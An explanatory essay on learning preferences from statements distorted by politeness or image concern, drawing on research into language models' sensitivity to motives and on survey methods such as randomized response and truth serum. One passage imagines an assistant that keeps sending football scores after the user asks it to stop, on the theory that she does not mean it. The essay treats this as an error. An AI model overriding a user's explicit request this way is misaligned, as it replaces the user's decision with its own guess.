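A learner that looks for hidden aims can also be wrong about people. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat a person who is trying to teach as if she were not, or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who takes any good route, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a *pedagogic* person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

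Now the robot sees someone use the pavement. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a robot that expects a literal person gives "grass is forbidden" a probability of two thirds. A robot that expects a teacher is certain of it. The first robot has concluded too little if the person was teaching, and the second has concluded too much if she was just walking.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one in any game where person and robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $H_0$ for the literal person and $R_0$ for the robot that responds best to her, $H_1$ for a person who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ for the robot that responds best to this teacher. Then

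$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first step holds because $R_0$ is the best response to a literal person. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $R_0$ as a literal person does. The third holds because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. So a teacher paired with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person paired with a robot that expects teaching.

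They tested this on earlier data from 60 online participants, who moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that its points would be added to theirs. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

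One reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of the people who were trying to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot built on the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the first robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers did not identify.

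Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. Milli and Dragan show that such a model can even make inference worse. Their example can be restated with dinner guests. Three guests dislike a dish; two of them say "not for me" and one says "it's fine". Six guests like it; two of them say "it's fine" and four say "loved it". One host has a speaker model that matches these frequencies exactly, and she starts from an even chance that any guest liked the dish. After hearing "it's fine", she still puts that chance at 0.5. A second host differs only in wrongly believing that guests who like a dish say "it's fine" two times in three, so she puts the chance at 0.67. She predicts guests' words less well but is right about "it's fine", since two of the three guests who said it liked the dish. Both hosts start from a wrong prior, since twice as many guests liked the dish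 as disliked it, and the second host's wrong speaker model happens to offset that error.

The theorem doesn't cover the polite guest, because its second step requires the person to change her behaviour in a way that helps a literal listener, and politeness misleads one. The next table uses the guests from the first section, who are equally likely to be hungry or sated. It shows the average squared gap between the host's probability that a guest is hungry and the truth (1 if he is, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a host who ignored the answers would score 0.25.

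| | Guest reports directly | Guest is polite |
|---|---|---|
| Host takes answers literally | 0.048 | 0.295 |
| Host allows for politeness | 0.106 | 0.206 |

Here, taking statements literally is the worse mistake, and the literal host, like the literal audience at the park meeting, would do better to ignore them. But looking for politeness that isn't there more than doubles the other host's error. The safer assumption therefore depends on how common the motive is and how strongly it distorts what people say.

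### Inventing motives

A learner that is too quick to suspect motives may become impossible to correct. If a host believes that hungry and full guests are equally likely to say "no", she learns nothing when a guest says it. She may give another plateful to a guest who has had enough, and if he protests, she can attribute that to manners too. The robots that expected a general lesson from advice about a single patch of mushrooms made a similar mistake by reading more into the advice than the speaker meant.

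Suppose Nadia now asks her assistant to stop sending football scores. An assistant that has learned to discount her wish for serious news might decide that she is only describing another ideal, and keep sending them. But she may have recorded the match and not want to know the result. Her statement is a request as well as evidence about her tastes, and the assistant can stop the scores without settling what she privately prefers. If it overrides her, she will notice, whereas her thanks could hide its earlier mistake.

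### Do language models notice motives?

If a language model serves as the speaker model, which of these errors it makes depends on how it judges speakers' motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this judgment in three ways.

In the first test, a counting game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw either another player's deliberate advice or that player's own answer, which they had "spied". Like people, the models changed their answers more after spying than after receiving advice. Their answers also depended on whether the other player would gain from misleading them.

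In the second test, someone recommended a financial, property or medical option. The recommender ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' reactions with a rational listener who assumes that the speaker maximizes

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

where $R_L$ is the benefit to the listener, $R_S$ the benefit to the speaker, and $\lambda$ the speaker's benevolence. They first asked each model to rate the speaker's trustworthiness and incentive. The score is the correlation between how far the recommendation swayed the model and how far it should have, given the model's own ratings. GPT-4o scored 0.91. The models that reasoned before answering did worse, with 0.71 for o1, 0.72 for o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

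The third test used 300 real YouTube sponsorship messages with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to nearly zero, but partly recovered when the researchers told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The sponsorship figures below are averages over four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Short scenarios | Sponsorships | Sponsorships, with a reminder about motives |
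|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

These scores measure whether a model acts on its own view of the speaker, not whether that view is right. Correlations were generally higher for short messages than for long ones, probably because the extra detail distracted the models.

These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap between what they can judge and what they do. *Under the Influence* tested six models from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on finding a safe download, choosing a second-hand bargain and selecting a software fix. Misleading advice lowered their success rate by about 40 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models generally rated the harmful ones as harmful. A warning that the advice might be manipulative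 recovered a little under half of the loss, but it also lowered success by about 16 points when the advice was honest. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found the same gap in how six models handle statistics. The models reliably detected fabricated figures when examining a single source, but treated such figures as valid when combining several sources. Models may also be too charitable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models understated malice and overstated virtue compared with people's ratings of motives in a scenario. A learner with that tendency would be prone to mistake a bargaining position for a sincere limit.

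### Implied meaning

Even a cooperative speaker leaves things unsaid. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRAGREST* that language models often default to literal interpretations. They trained models to compare what a speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else, as a pragmatic learner does. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, rose from 81.7% to 85.8% on a broad test of implied meaning, and from 82.7% to 86.5% on deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no. Both scores were within a point of the available estimates for people. Similar training without this comparison reached 84.6% and 84.3%, so most of the gain on the first test, and nearly half on the second, came from general practice with implied meaning.

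In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), models played a party game in which a listener hears a clue and guesses a number on a scale between two opposites. For example, the clue "early winter" stood for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people guessed 76 on average. The largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But people's guesses varied more than the models'. A learner that used such a model to interpret vague statements could therefore get the typical meaning right and still be too sure of what a particular speaker meant.

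### Do language models update like Bayesians?

A learner also has to combine evidence over time. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's flight recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user chose. Without fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B matched the assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%, even though that assistant was sometimes wrong. The model trained on true choices also seemed to encode more information about the user than it used in its recommendations.

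More recent models can do the calculation without special training. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update during a conversation. But models that can reason and run code came close to the correct probabilities, even in problems with no exact formula. One task was to identify invented proteins from experimental results.

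Neither study tested a speaker model. The flight users always chose the option they liked best, and the researchers controlled how likely each protein was to produce each result. In a conversation, the learner has to supply its own probabilities for what a speaker with a given preference will say. If it assumes that hungry guests say "no" only 5% of the time, it will calculate odds of 361 to 1 that the polite guest doesn't want seconds, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

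## Ways to separate a preference from the motive for stating it

Even a learner with perfect arithmetic can usually explain a stated preference in more than one way. Suppose people rate their love of opera from 0 to 10, and everyone adds a point to her true rating for each unit of image concern. Vera says 9. Her true rating may be 9, with no image concern, or 5, with an image concern of 4. In either case, she will say 9 again if the same friends ask her next week. A listener who knows how common each combination is can work out which is more probable, but repeated answers to the same friends will never show which is true. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which means whether the available data could, in principle, single out one preference as the true one.

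### Why watching people is not enough

A sceptical friend might ignore what Vera says and watch what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour has the same problem. They describe a person by her reward function $R$ and her *planner* $p$, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including all her biases and mistakes. Her *policy* $\pi$, or what she would do in every possible situation, is then

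$$\pi = p(R)$$

The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$. For any reward function whatever, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. If Vera goes to the opera every month, all of these explanations fit:

- She loves opera and is fairly good at getting what she wants.
- She hates opera and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing and goes out of pure reflex.
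- She wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what she does, and she is perfectly good at it.

Most people would dismiss all but the first explanation as contrived, but a preference for simpler explanations doesn't justify this if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate each one. Any explanation that fits Vera's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. The reflex explanation contains little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation has to add details, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what she decides to pay for a ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that these details make it longer. The explanation that she hates opera is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one for her wants and one for her planner, so the two are too close in length for this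 measure to separate them.

More observation doesn't help either, unless we can assume that people choose sensibly. With that assumption, watching a traveller book from different lists of flights can separate a taste for JetBlue from a taste for expensive flights. Armstrong and Mindermann don't make the assumption, but they let the learner know what the person would do in every situation. Even then, whatever the learner does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

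In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win a big pot, and think he has the tens because he seems so confident. These aims are opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call.

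If Alice loses to Bob and says afterwards, "I just wanted to win," her statement doesn't settle what she wanted, because she would be unlikely to admit it if she had lost on purpose to charm him. Speaking is also behaviour, so without limits on what her motives might be, any statement is compatible with any preference. Asking about her motive only produces another statement. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with trivial factors such as the order of the questions.

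In practice, we would watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that interpreting her play would rely on many assumptions about people. They call beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational *normative assumptions*. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share many of these assumptions. So although the theorem rules out learning preferences with no assumptions, a modest and plausible one may be enough.

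### Changing the audience

If Vera's taste for opera stays the same while her audience changes, any change in what she says comes from the audience. Suppose she rates opera 9 in front of twenty friends and 7 in front of ten. If her exaggeration is proportional to the number of listeners, she adds two points for every ten people, so she would say 5 with nobody listening. If the first ten listeners matter more to her than the next ten, her true rating is below 5. She may also raise her second rating to seem consistent with the 9 she remembers giving.

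Braghieri avoided the problem of consistency by showing each student only one set of instructions, public or private. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect of an audience, but not how much any one student changed her answers because of it. This design can also correct comparisons between groups. In his 2021 draft, the gap between liberal students and the rest was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so anyone who relied on the public answers would have underestimated how much the two groups disagreed.

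He measured lost information by how well answers predicted facts such as students' donations. This measure also requires the assumption that those facts are related to image concern only through the students' opinions. If image-conscious students gave more to charity whatever they thought of the cause, public answers would predict donations partly by revealing who is image-conscious, and the comparison would understate how much information about opinions had been lost.

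People have motives when they answer in private, too. A woman filling out a questionnaire alone may tick "I love opera" because she likes to think of herself as an opera lover. In their review of research, Bénabou and Henkel link self-image to selective memory, self-deception and the tendency to overstate what one would pay.

Another approach is to measure each person's image concern separately, as Henry and Sonntag's *Measuring Image Concerns* does with an experimental game. About a third of participants seemed not to care at all how others saw them, and another third to care a great deal. If the audience at the park meeting knew each resident's image concern, it could subtract the right amount from each report and recover every preference exactly. But this works only if people care about their image as much at a public meeting as they do in the game.

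### Hiding one answer among many

Suppose a large company wants to know how many of its staff would like a new manager. It asks 1,000 of them to toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads must say "yes", and anyone who gets tails must answer truthfully. If 60% say "yes", the heads account for about 50 percentage points. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10 out of 50, or 20%, of the staff want a new manager.

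This is a form of *randomized response*, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 with a slightly different design. It protects people who say "yes", because the coin toss may have required that answer. If an employee says "yes", the chance that she wants her manager gone is only 33%. But a "no" shows that she doesn't, so a nervous employee is safest saying "no" whatever the coin shows. If one employee in ten did that, 54% would say "yes" and the estimate would fall from 20% to 8%. The method therefore depends heavily on people trusting it enough to follow the instructions. A die can make both answers deniable, for instance if a one means "say yes", a six means "say no" and any other number means "tell the truth".

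The company could also hide each answer in a list experiment. It would give half the staff four harmless statements, such as "I would like longer breaks", and ask how many they agree with. The other half would see the same four plus "I would like a new manager". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.2 suggests that 20% want a new manager.

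In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with, and one group's list adds a sensitive statement to four harmless ones. The method requires people to count honestly, and the extra statement mustn't change how they respond to the others. Someone who answers "five" also reveals that she agrees with the sensitive statement, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would accept together.

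Both methods give up precision for this protection. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error from chance alone. If the true rate is 20%, asking 1,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, assuming they all told the truth. The coin method raises this to about 3.1 points, so the company would need six times as many people to match the direct question. The list method raises it to about 6.3 points if individual counts have a standard deviation of 1.

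Both methods can help when one group is under more pressure than another, though neither identifies individuals. The company could have agency workers and permanent staff each answer with coins, then compare the two groups' rates without mistaking the agency workers' caution for satisfaction.

### Making the truth the best bid

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) devised a way to find out what something is worth to a person. Vera, for example, names the most she would pay for an opera ticket, and then a machine draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the ticket at that price. Otherwise she doesn't buy it. Her figure affects whether she buys the ticket, but not the price she pays.

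Suppose the ticket is worth $40 to her and every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely. If she says $60, there is a 20% chance that the price falls between $40 and $60, in which case she overpays by $10 on average. The exaggeration therefore loses her $2 on average. If she says $30, she may miss a ticket at $35 that she would have been glad to buy. In general, naming $b$ instead of the truth loses her

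$$\frac{(b-40)^2}{200}$$

This has the same form as the lying cost at the park meeting, so the method gives even a speaker who doesn't mind lying a reason to stay close to the truth. The method assumes that she cares only about the ticket and the money. But if her friends can see her bid, and looking more cultured is worth 10 cents to her for each extra dollar she bids, her best bid is $50. The exaggeration loses her only 50 cents on average.

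*Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested how the method works when people care about looking good. About 700 participants could take money for themselves or direct €350 to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, enough to save one life on average. Some faced a single offer of €100. Others stated their choice for each of a range of amounts up to €200, knowing that one amount would be drawn. This gives the same incentives as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The table shows how many gave up €100 to save a life.

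| | Single offer | Range of amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could trace the choices | 59% | 48% |
| Other people would observe and judge them | 63% | 72% |

The researchers had predicted this reversal. When image matters a lot, people can look good by saying they would turn down €200, and this will probably cost them less than €200 because the amount drawn will probably be smaller. When image matters only a little, the range of amounts has the opposite effect, because someone who cares little about the charity would have to turn down large sums to pass for someone who cares a lot, so she doesn't try.

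The evidence is weak, since the results were significant only at the 6 to 7 percent level, and Bénabou and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. In a further test with 366 people, the two methods gave similar results for a university voucher, which doesn't reflect on anyone's morals. In their model, the methods should also agree when nobody cares about image. The gap in the first row may therefore be a sign that people were still trying to impress themselves when no one else could trace their choices.

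### Scoring answers that nobody can check

The price method needs something to sell. For a question such as "Do you love opera?", there may be nothing to sell and no record to check. Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* for such questions in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer then scores

$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave this answer}}{\text{typical prediction of that share}}$$

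where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. People therefore earn most for giving answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

Truth pays because a person's own taste is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of the town loves opera, and starts out thinking these equally likely. An opera lover should raise the probability of the 60% figure to 0.75, and so predict that half the town loves opera. Someone who doesn't love it should lower the probability to 0.33 and predict a third. Each therefore expects the others, on average, to underestimate how common her own taste is. If everyone else is truthful, the answers score as follows:

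| | If 60% love opera | If 20% love opera |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction of the share who love opera | 43% | 36% |
| Score for "I love opera" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "I don't love opera" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

An opera lover can expect +0.11 if she tells the truth and −0.19 if she lies. Someone who doesn't love opera can expect +0.05 for the truth and −0.28 for a lie.

The organizer doesn't need to know what people believe about the town, but the method assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs, draw the right conclusions from their own tastes and expect each other to be truthful. A woman who thinks her love of opera is a personal oddity won't treat it as evidence about her neighbours, so she loses the incentive to admit it. The method may therefore be least reliable where a false consensus has convinced dissenters that they are nearly alone. The payment must also be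 worth more to people than the good impression they could make by lying.

### Promising to give statements less weight

A listener can also reduce exaggeration by giving less weight to what she hears. In the park meeting example where residents differed in image concern, the audience settled on giving each report a weight of about 0.68. That was the best weight given how residents spoke, but they had chosen how to speak in response to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a listener in this position gains by committing in advance to a lower weight.

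Suppose the audience announces a weight $s$ and keeps to it. Each unit of image concern then adds $s$ to a resident's report. Once the audience has subtracted the average exaggeration, its mean squared error is

$$(1-s)^2 + s^4$$

The first term comes from real differences in preference that the audience ignores, and the second comes from differences in image concern that the audience mistakes for differences in preference. Lowering $s$ shrinks the second term because residents exaggerate less and the audience gives less weight to the exaggeration that remains. The error is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and falls to its minimum of 0.29 at a weight of about 0.59.

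The audience then has a reason to break its promise. Residents who expected a weight of 0.59 have exaggerated less, so the best weight for their reports is now 0.74, which would cut the error to 0.26. If residents expect the audience to do this, they will exaggerate more, and the weight will return to 0.68. A listener with many competitors may also be unable to keep such a promise. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that doesn't make full use of credit scores will lose out to banks that do.

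The gain depends on people differing in how much they exaggerate. The advice can reverse if the listener wants to learn about the image concern itself, as an employer hiring salespeople might. The promise should also be moderate. In this model, when preferences and image concern are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight the listener would otherwise settle on.

### Listening for lies

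Armstrong has also proposed training an AI system to recognize when people are lying about facts and then applying it to what they say about their values. Researchers can check factual claims, so they would know which training examples were lies. The proposal assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

He expects this because people have a mental model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others, which is why they often agree about what someone wants. Their own values therefore feel like facts, and misstating those values should produce the same hesitations and grimaces as any other lie. This argument is still subject to his theorem with Mindermann, because the resemblance it relies on is itself a normative assumption.

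One objection to using lie detectors is that people who claim values they don't have often believe what they say. A man who calls himself an animal lover may not notice that he treats animals badly. A lie detector can't show that his claim is false, because he believes it.

Suppose 100 people say that they love animals. Of these, 70 are right, 10 are lying, and 20 are sincere but wrong about themselves. A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of sincere statements would flag 8 of the liars and 9 of the 90 sincere people. Of the 83 people left, 63 love animals, or 76%, compared with 70% of the original group. Of the 20 false claims that remain, 18 come from people who believe them.

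It would also be hard to test whether the detector works on values. Researchers could assign people preferences and ask some of them to lie about these, but an assigned preference is a fact the person has been told. To test the detector on people's own values, researchers would need to know those values by some other means.

### Which methods suit a conversation with an AI system

Coin tosses, lists and the truth serum all need many people to answer the same fixed question, so they would not help an assistant decide whether to book Vera an opera ticket. These methods suit controlled surveys, such as one by a company that wants to know what share of its users dislike an assistant's manner but are too polite to say so. A user's phone could toss the coin before sending the answer.

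An assistant that shops for someone can use the logic of the random price, though. The user in the newspaper example would have paid $9 a month but named $5 in the hope of a discount. If the assistant promises to hide her limit from the seller and to accept any offer within it, the limit she names can't affect the price. She then has no reason to name less than $9, unless she expects a cheaper offer to follow and wants the assistant to wait for it. If she names $9, she gets the $8 subscription. If she suspects that the assistant works for the seller, she will go back to saying $5.

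Audiences also change in ordinary conversation, without an experimenter. Farah may say in the housemates' group chat that curry is fine, then tell the assistant privately that she was hoping for sushi. The difference is informative, but nobody assigned the audiences at random, and she may prefer curry when the others are eating it. The assistant is an audience too, and people describe themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them. A mode in which the assistant keeps no record would come closer to privacy, if users believed that nothing was recorded.

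A developer could publish a rule that star ratings count for less than users' later choices. This would reduce exaggeration only if users knew the rule and trusted the developer to keep it. The developer should give less weight to statements used as evidence of taste, but not to requests.

A lie detector could run during any conversation, but users who knew about it would have a reason to tailor their statements to it too. It might also flag polite remarks like Nadia's "Thanks, that's great!" about a digest she didn't want. The assistant could have learned more about what she wanted by adding some football to that digest and seeing whether she opened it.

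## Whether the public statement or the private preference should count

Suppose the assistant does add football to Nadia's digest, and she opens it every morning. The assistant now has a rough idea of what she likes to read at breakfast, but she has also told it that she wants more serious news. More data about her habits won't settle which preference the assistant should follow, because that depends on what it ought to do for her.

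### Counting only the private preference

One answer is that the private preference should count, and that any difference between it and the public statement is measurement error. Secret ballots rest on this idea. The best argument for it is that some people can't speak freely. Support for authoritarian regimes is about 14 points higher in direct answers than in list experiments, which conceal individual answers, so treating the direct answers as what citizens want would mean counting support that people stated out of fear of the authorities.

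But some preferences depend on having an audience. A man who spends two days cooking for friends wants them to enjoy the meal, and he might make a sandwich instead if nobody could ever find out. Political views can depend on company too. *How We Do Things with Surveys* cites an experiment by Groenendyk and colleagues (2023), in which people gave more consistently ideological answers after estimating where their own side stood. They may have been conforming for show, but if they care about standing with their side, they may have no truer opinions for a better survey to find.

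Watching what people do doesn't isolate the private preference either. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) points out that people also choose things to keep up with the neighbours, to signal loyalty to a group, or because they can no longer get to work without the product. He quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1938 paper introduced *revealed preference*, inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Samuelson warned that nothing in this work touched on the problem of welfare.

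### Counting the wish to be well regarded

People want to be well regarded, so perhaps the model should count this as another preference. Suppose more stew is worth 1 unit to the hungry dinner guest, and looking greedy loses him 1.4. If the host realizes he didn't mean his "no" and heaps his plate in front of everyone, he is 0.4 worse off than if she had believed him. If she gives everybody another spoonful without asking, he gains the whole unit. A host who considers only his appetite has no reason to prefer the more tactful way of feeding him.

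*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of methods that learn a reward function from people. It argues that these methods treat preferences as reflecting each person's own welfare, when some preferences depend on social norms.

Esteem is partly a competition, though, so it is hard to add up. When all the residents at the park meeting cared equally about their image, each bore a lying cost of 0.5 and the audience still wasn't fooled. Total esteem would have been the same if nobody had spoken, because the keen residents gained what the lukewarm ones lost. A council that counted every resident's wish for esteem would therefore do best to hold a secret ballot, which would spare each of them the lying cost. So one can accept image concern as a real preference and still refuse to take the statements it produces at face value.

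It also matters exactly what the person wants. An agency worker who praises the new rota wants to look content so that she keeps her job, but she doesn't want its night shifts. Some people wish they cared less about what others think, so a model that gives full weight to their concern for their image serves a desire they would rather not have.

### Counting what people endorse

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. His example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The man wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. If he takes the drug, he acts on the desire he wanted to resist. Frankfurt contrasts him with a doctor who wants to feel a craving in order to understand her patients, but does not want to act on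 it. Like the addict, Nadia wants one desire to prevail, in her case her interest in serious news at breakfast, and a digest that follows her clicks makes it easier to act on her competing interests.

Philosophers call a statement that expresses the speaker's own present state of mind, such as "I want to go home", an *avowal*. Listeners don't normally ask the speaker for evidence, and her special standing is called *first-person authority*. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), traces this authority to the way people answer questions about their own minds. A woman asked whether she wants to change jobs usually thinks about the jobs and makes up her mind, and her answer commits her to what she has decided. Moran contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She may be right to believe it, but she believes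 it as she might believe something about another person.

Dorit Bar-On's explanation, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), suits simpler wants better. A child who used to reach for a toy learns to say that she wants it, and the words express the desire as directly as the reaching did. Unlike reaching, the words can be false, but the child isn't reporting something she found by looking inward. Neither account attributes the authority to observing oneself well. People can therefore speak with authority about what they want and still be poor at explaining or predicting their own choices, as the office workers who overrated urgency seem to have been.

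Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by criticising the word "preference", which can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. Nadia chooses football and likes it, yet judges serious news better, so a single number for each kind of article hides the conflict between her choice and her judgment. They propose modelling a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several values, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Sometimes she can't weigh them, and then she has no preference for a learner to find. They also object that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how to pursue preferences but not which ones are worth having.

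Edelman tries to make the idea of an endorsed value testable by looking at what people pay attention to when they search for options. Someone may choose her words carefully at work because her boss fires people for imprecision, and be honest with friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship. To tell these apart, he would ask whether she would gladly let a clone do each one for her if the results were the same. She would probably hand over the careful speech and keep the honesty. In his proposal, only choices guided by policies like her honesty with friends count as expressions of value. A mother who takes a miserable job because it is the only way to feed her children has mainly shown that she needs a better situation.

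This would take an interview, and Edelman concedes that answering requires more introspection and articulacy than making a purchase, and that the answers are harder to verify. The interviewer is also an audience, so a person may be most tempted to try to look good when asked about her deepest values.

Gary Watson objected to giving endorsed desires priority in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that second-order desires are only more desires, so being second-order can't explain why they should take priority. Nadia may have picked up her ideal from a snobbish teacher and be better off with the football. But if the assistant decides that for her, it replaces her judgment with its own, and Edelman thinks it is hard to depart from people's choices without that kind of paternalism.

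### Asking what the answer is for

Another view is that no single target is right for every purpose. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, by the political scientists Michael Neblo, William Minozzi and Jon Green, makes the fullest argument for this view. Green's April 2026 CV still lists it as a working paper.

If a survey is meant to collect direct reports, a false claim to have voted is an error. The paper replies that it is an error only if the respondent was trying to report, and that researchers often ask about voting to measure civic engagement. In its example, a woman is so keen to vote that she crashes her car while speeding to the polls and never casts a ballot. If she told a pollster "no", her answer would be accurate but misleading about how much she cares about voting. She might say "yes" instead because she takes the question to be about intentions. She might take it literally but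 prefer to give a truer picture of herself, especially if there is no room to explain. Or she might guess that the researcher wants to measure civic commitment and give the more useful answer.

Few people who falsely claim to have voted have an excuse that good. Suppose 600 people in a sample of 1,000 voted, and 100 of the other 400 say they did. Official records are better for measuring turnout. But the two sources disagree only about those 100 people, so the survey answers are a better rough test of who is committed to voting if more than half of the 100 really are committed. The paper offers only indirect evidence on this, citing findings that people in groups more likely to vote, such as graduates, are also more likely to claim falsely that they did. That suggests they feel the norm, but someone can feel a norm strongly and do little about it. The paper acknowledges that such answers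 may show only that people want to be *seen* as willing to queue.

The paper argues that people keep to a norm partly because they expect others to, and they form those expectations from what others say. A respondent who says, out of party loyalty, that politicians may reject election results makes it a little easier for others to excuse a politician who does, whatever she believes. This effect also matters to a dispute about partisans who misstate facts to support their side. Prior and colleagues thought their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy", since citizens could still act on the truth they were concealing. The paper agrees with Malka and Adelman (2023), who asked why a concealed belief should guide someone's vote more than the loyalty that made her conceal it.

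Researchers would choose their wording to fit their purpose. They could ask which immigration policy someone personally believes in, which she would defend in public, what most people like her think, or how she would vote. They could also tell some respondents that elected representatives will see the results, or ask people afterwards whether they were mainly reporting a view or trying to do something else.

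The paper answers five objections:

- *Speech acts are too vague for rigorous science.* It replies that researchers who study only the literal content of answers are looking for their keys under the streetlight.
- *The approach is impractical.* Researchers already design surveys to reduce social desirability, and language software can now help classify what people are doing in open-ended answers. Such classifications would need checking, however.
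- *Everybody knows this already.* The reply is that one framework now covers findings that used to need separate explanations. It would be more convincing with successful predictions, and the paper suggests one to test, that people who cheer for their party in surveys also do so on social media.
- *Most people answer quickly, without any strategy.* People also say "hello" without planning to greet anyone. Moreover, false answers follow patterns, which careless ones would not.
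- *Interpretation will become chaotic.* Context already changes what answers mean, so it is better to have a theory of it.

The fourth reply is the strongest because it separates what an answer does from what the respondent planned. The last is weaker because if a researcher may decide after seeing the data that a false answer truly expressed something else, no answer can count against the survey. To avoid this, she would have to name the purpose in advance and check the answers against behaviour that fits it.

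The listener usually decides what a preference statement will be used for. A government, for example, may want to know what people will say in public so that it can measure obedience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding AI systems to standards that suit their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. This gives speakers some say, but it also brings back the original difficulty, because people negotiating over a standard have good reason to state their preferences strategically.

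### A say in how one is modelled

Nadia might have her own view about whether the assistant should go by her clicks or her resolutions. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, compares such views with ordinary communication. When he flashes his headlights at another driver, he relies on the driver's reasoning rather than a reflex. He expects the driver to work out that he has a reason for flashing, and that the reason is the state of the driver's own lights. This involves about four layers of one person modelling the other, and people seldom need more.

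Steiner argues that values need similar layers because they exist only as parts of a model of a person, and many models are possible. A model built from Nadia's clicks describes a football fan, while one built from her resolutions describes a reader of central bank reports. He proposes using the model that people think best represents them. But their preferences about models must also come from a model of them, and so on. One could search for a model according to which the person would choose that same model. Or one could stop after a few layers, as people do in conversation, where each new layer can ignore most of the detail below it.

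Steiner favours exploring the second route but recognises that the comparison with a driver flashing his lights fails. The driver holds all the layers in his own head, each inside the last, whereas each further layer of preferences about models needs a bigger model that contains the previous one. People also can't hold a complete model of themselves in mind to approve it.

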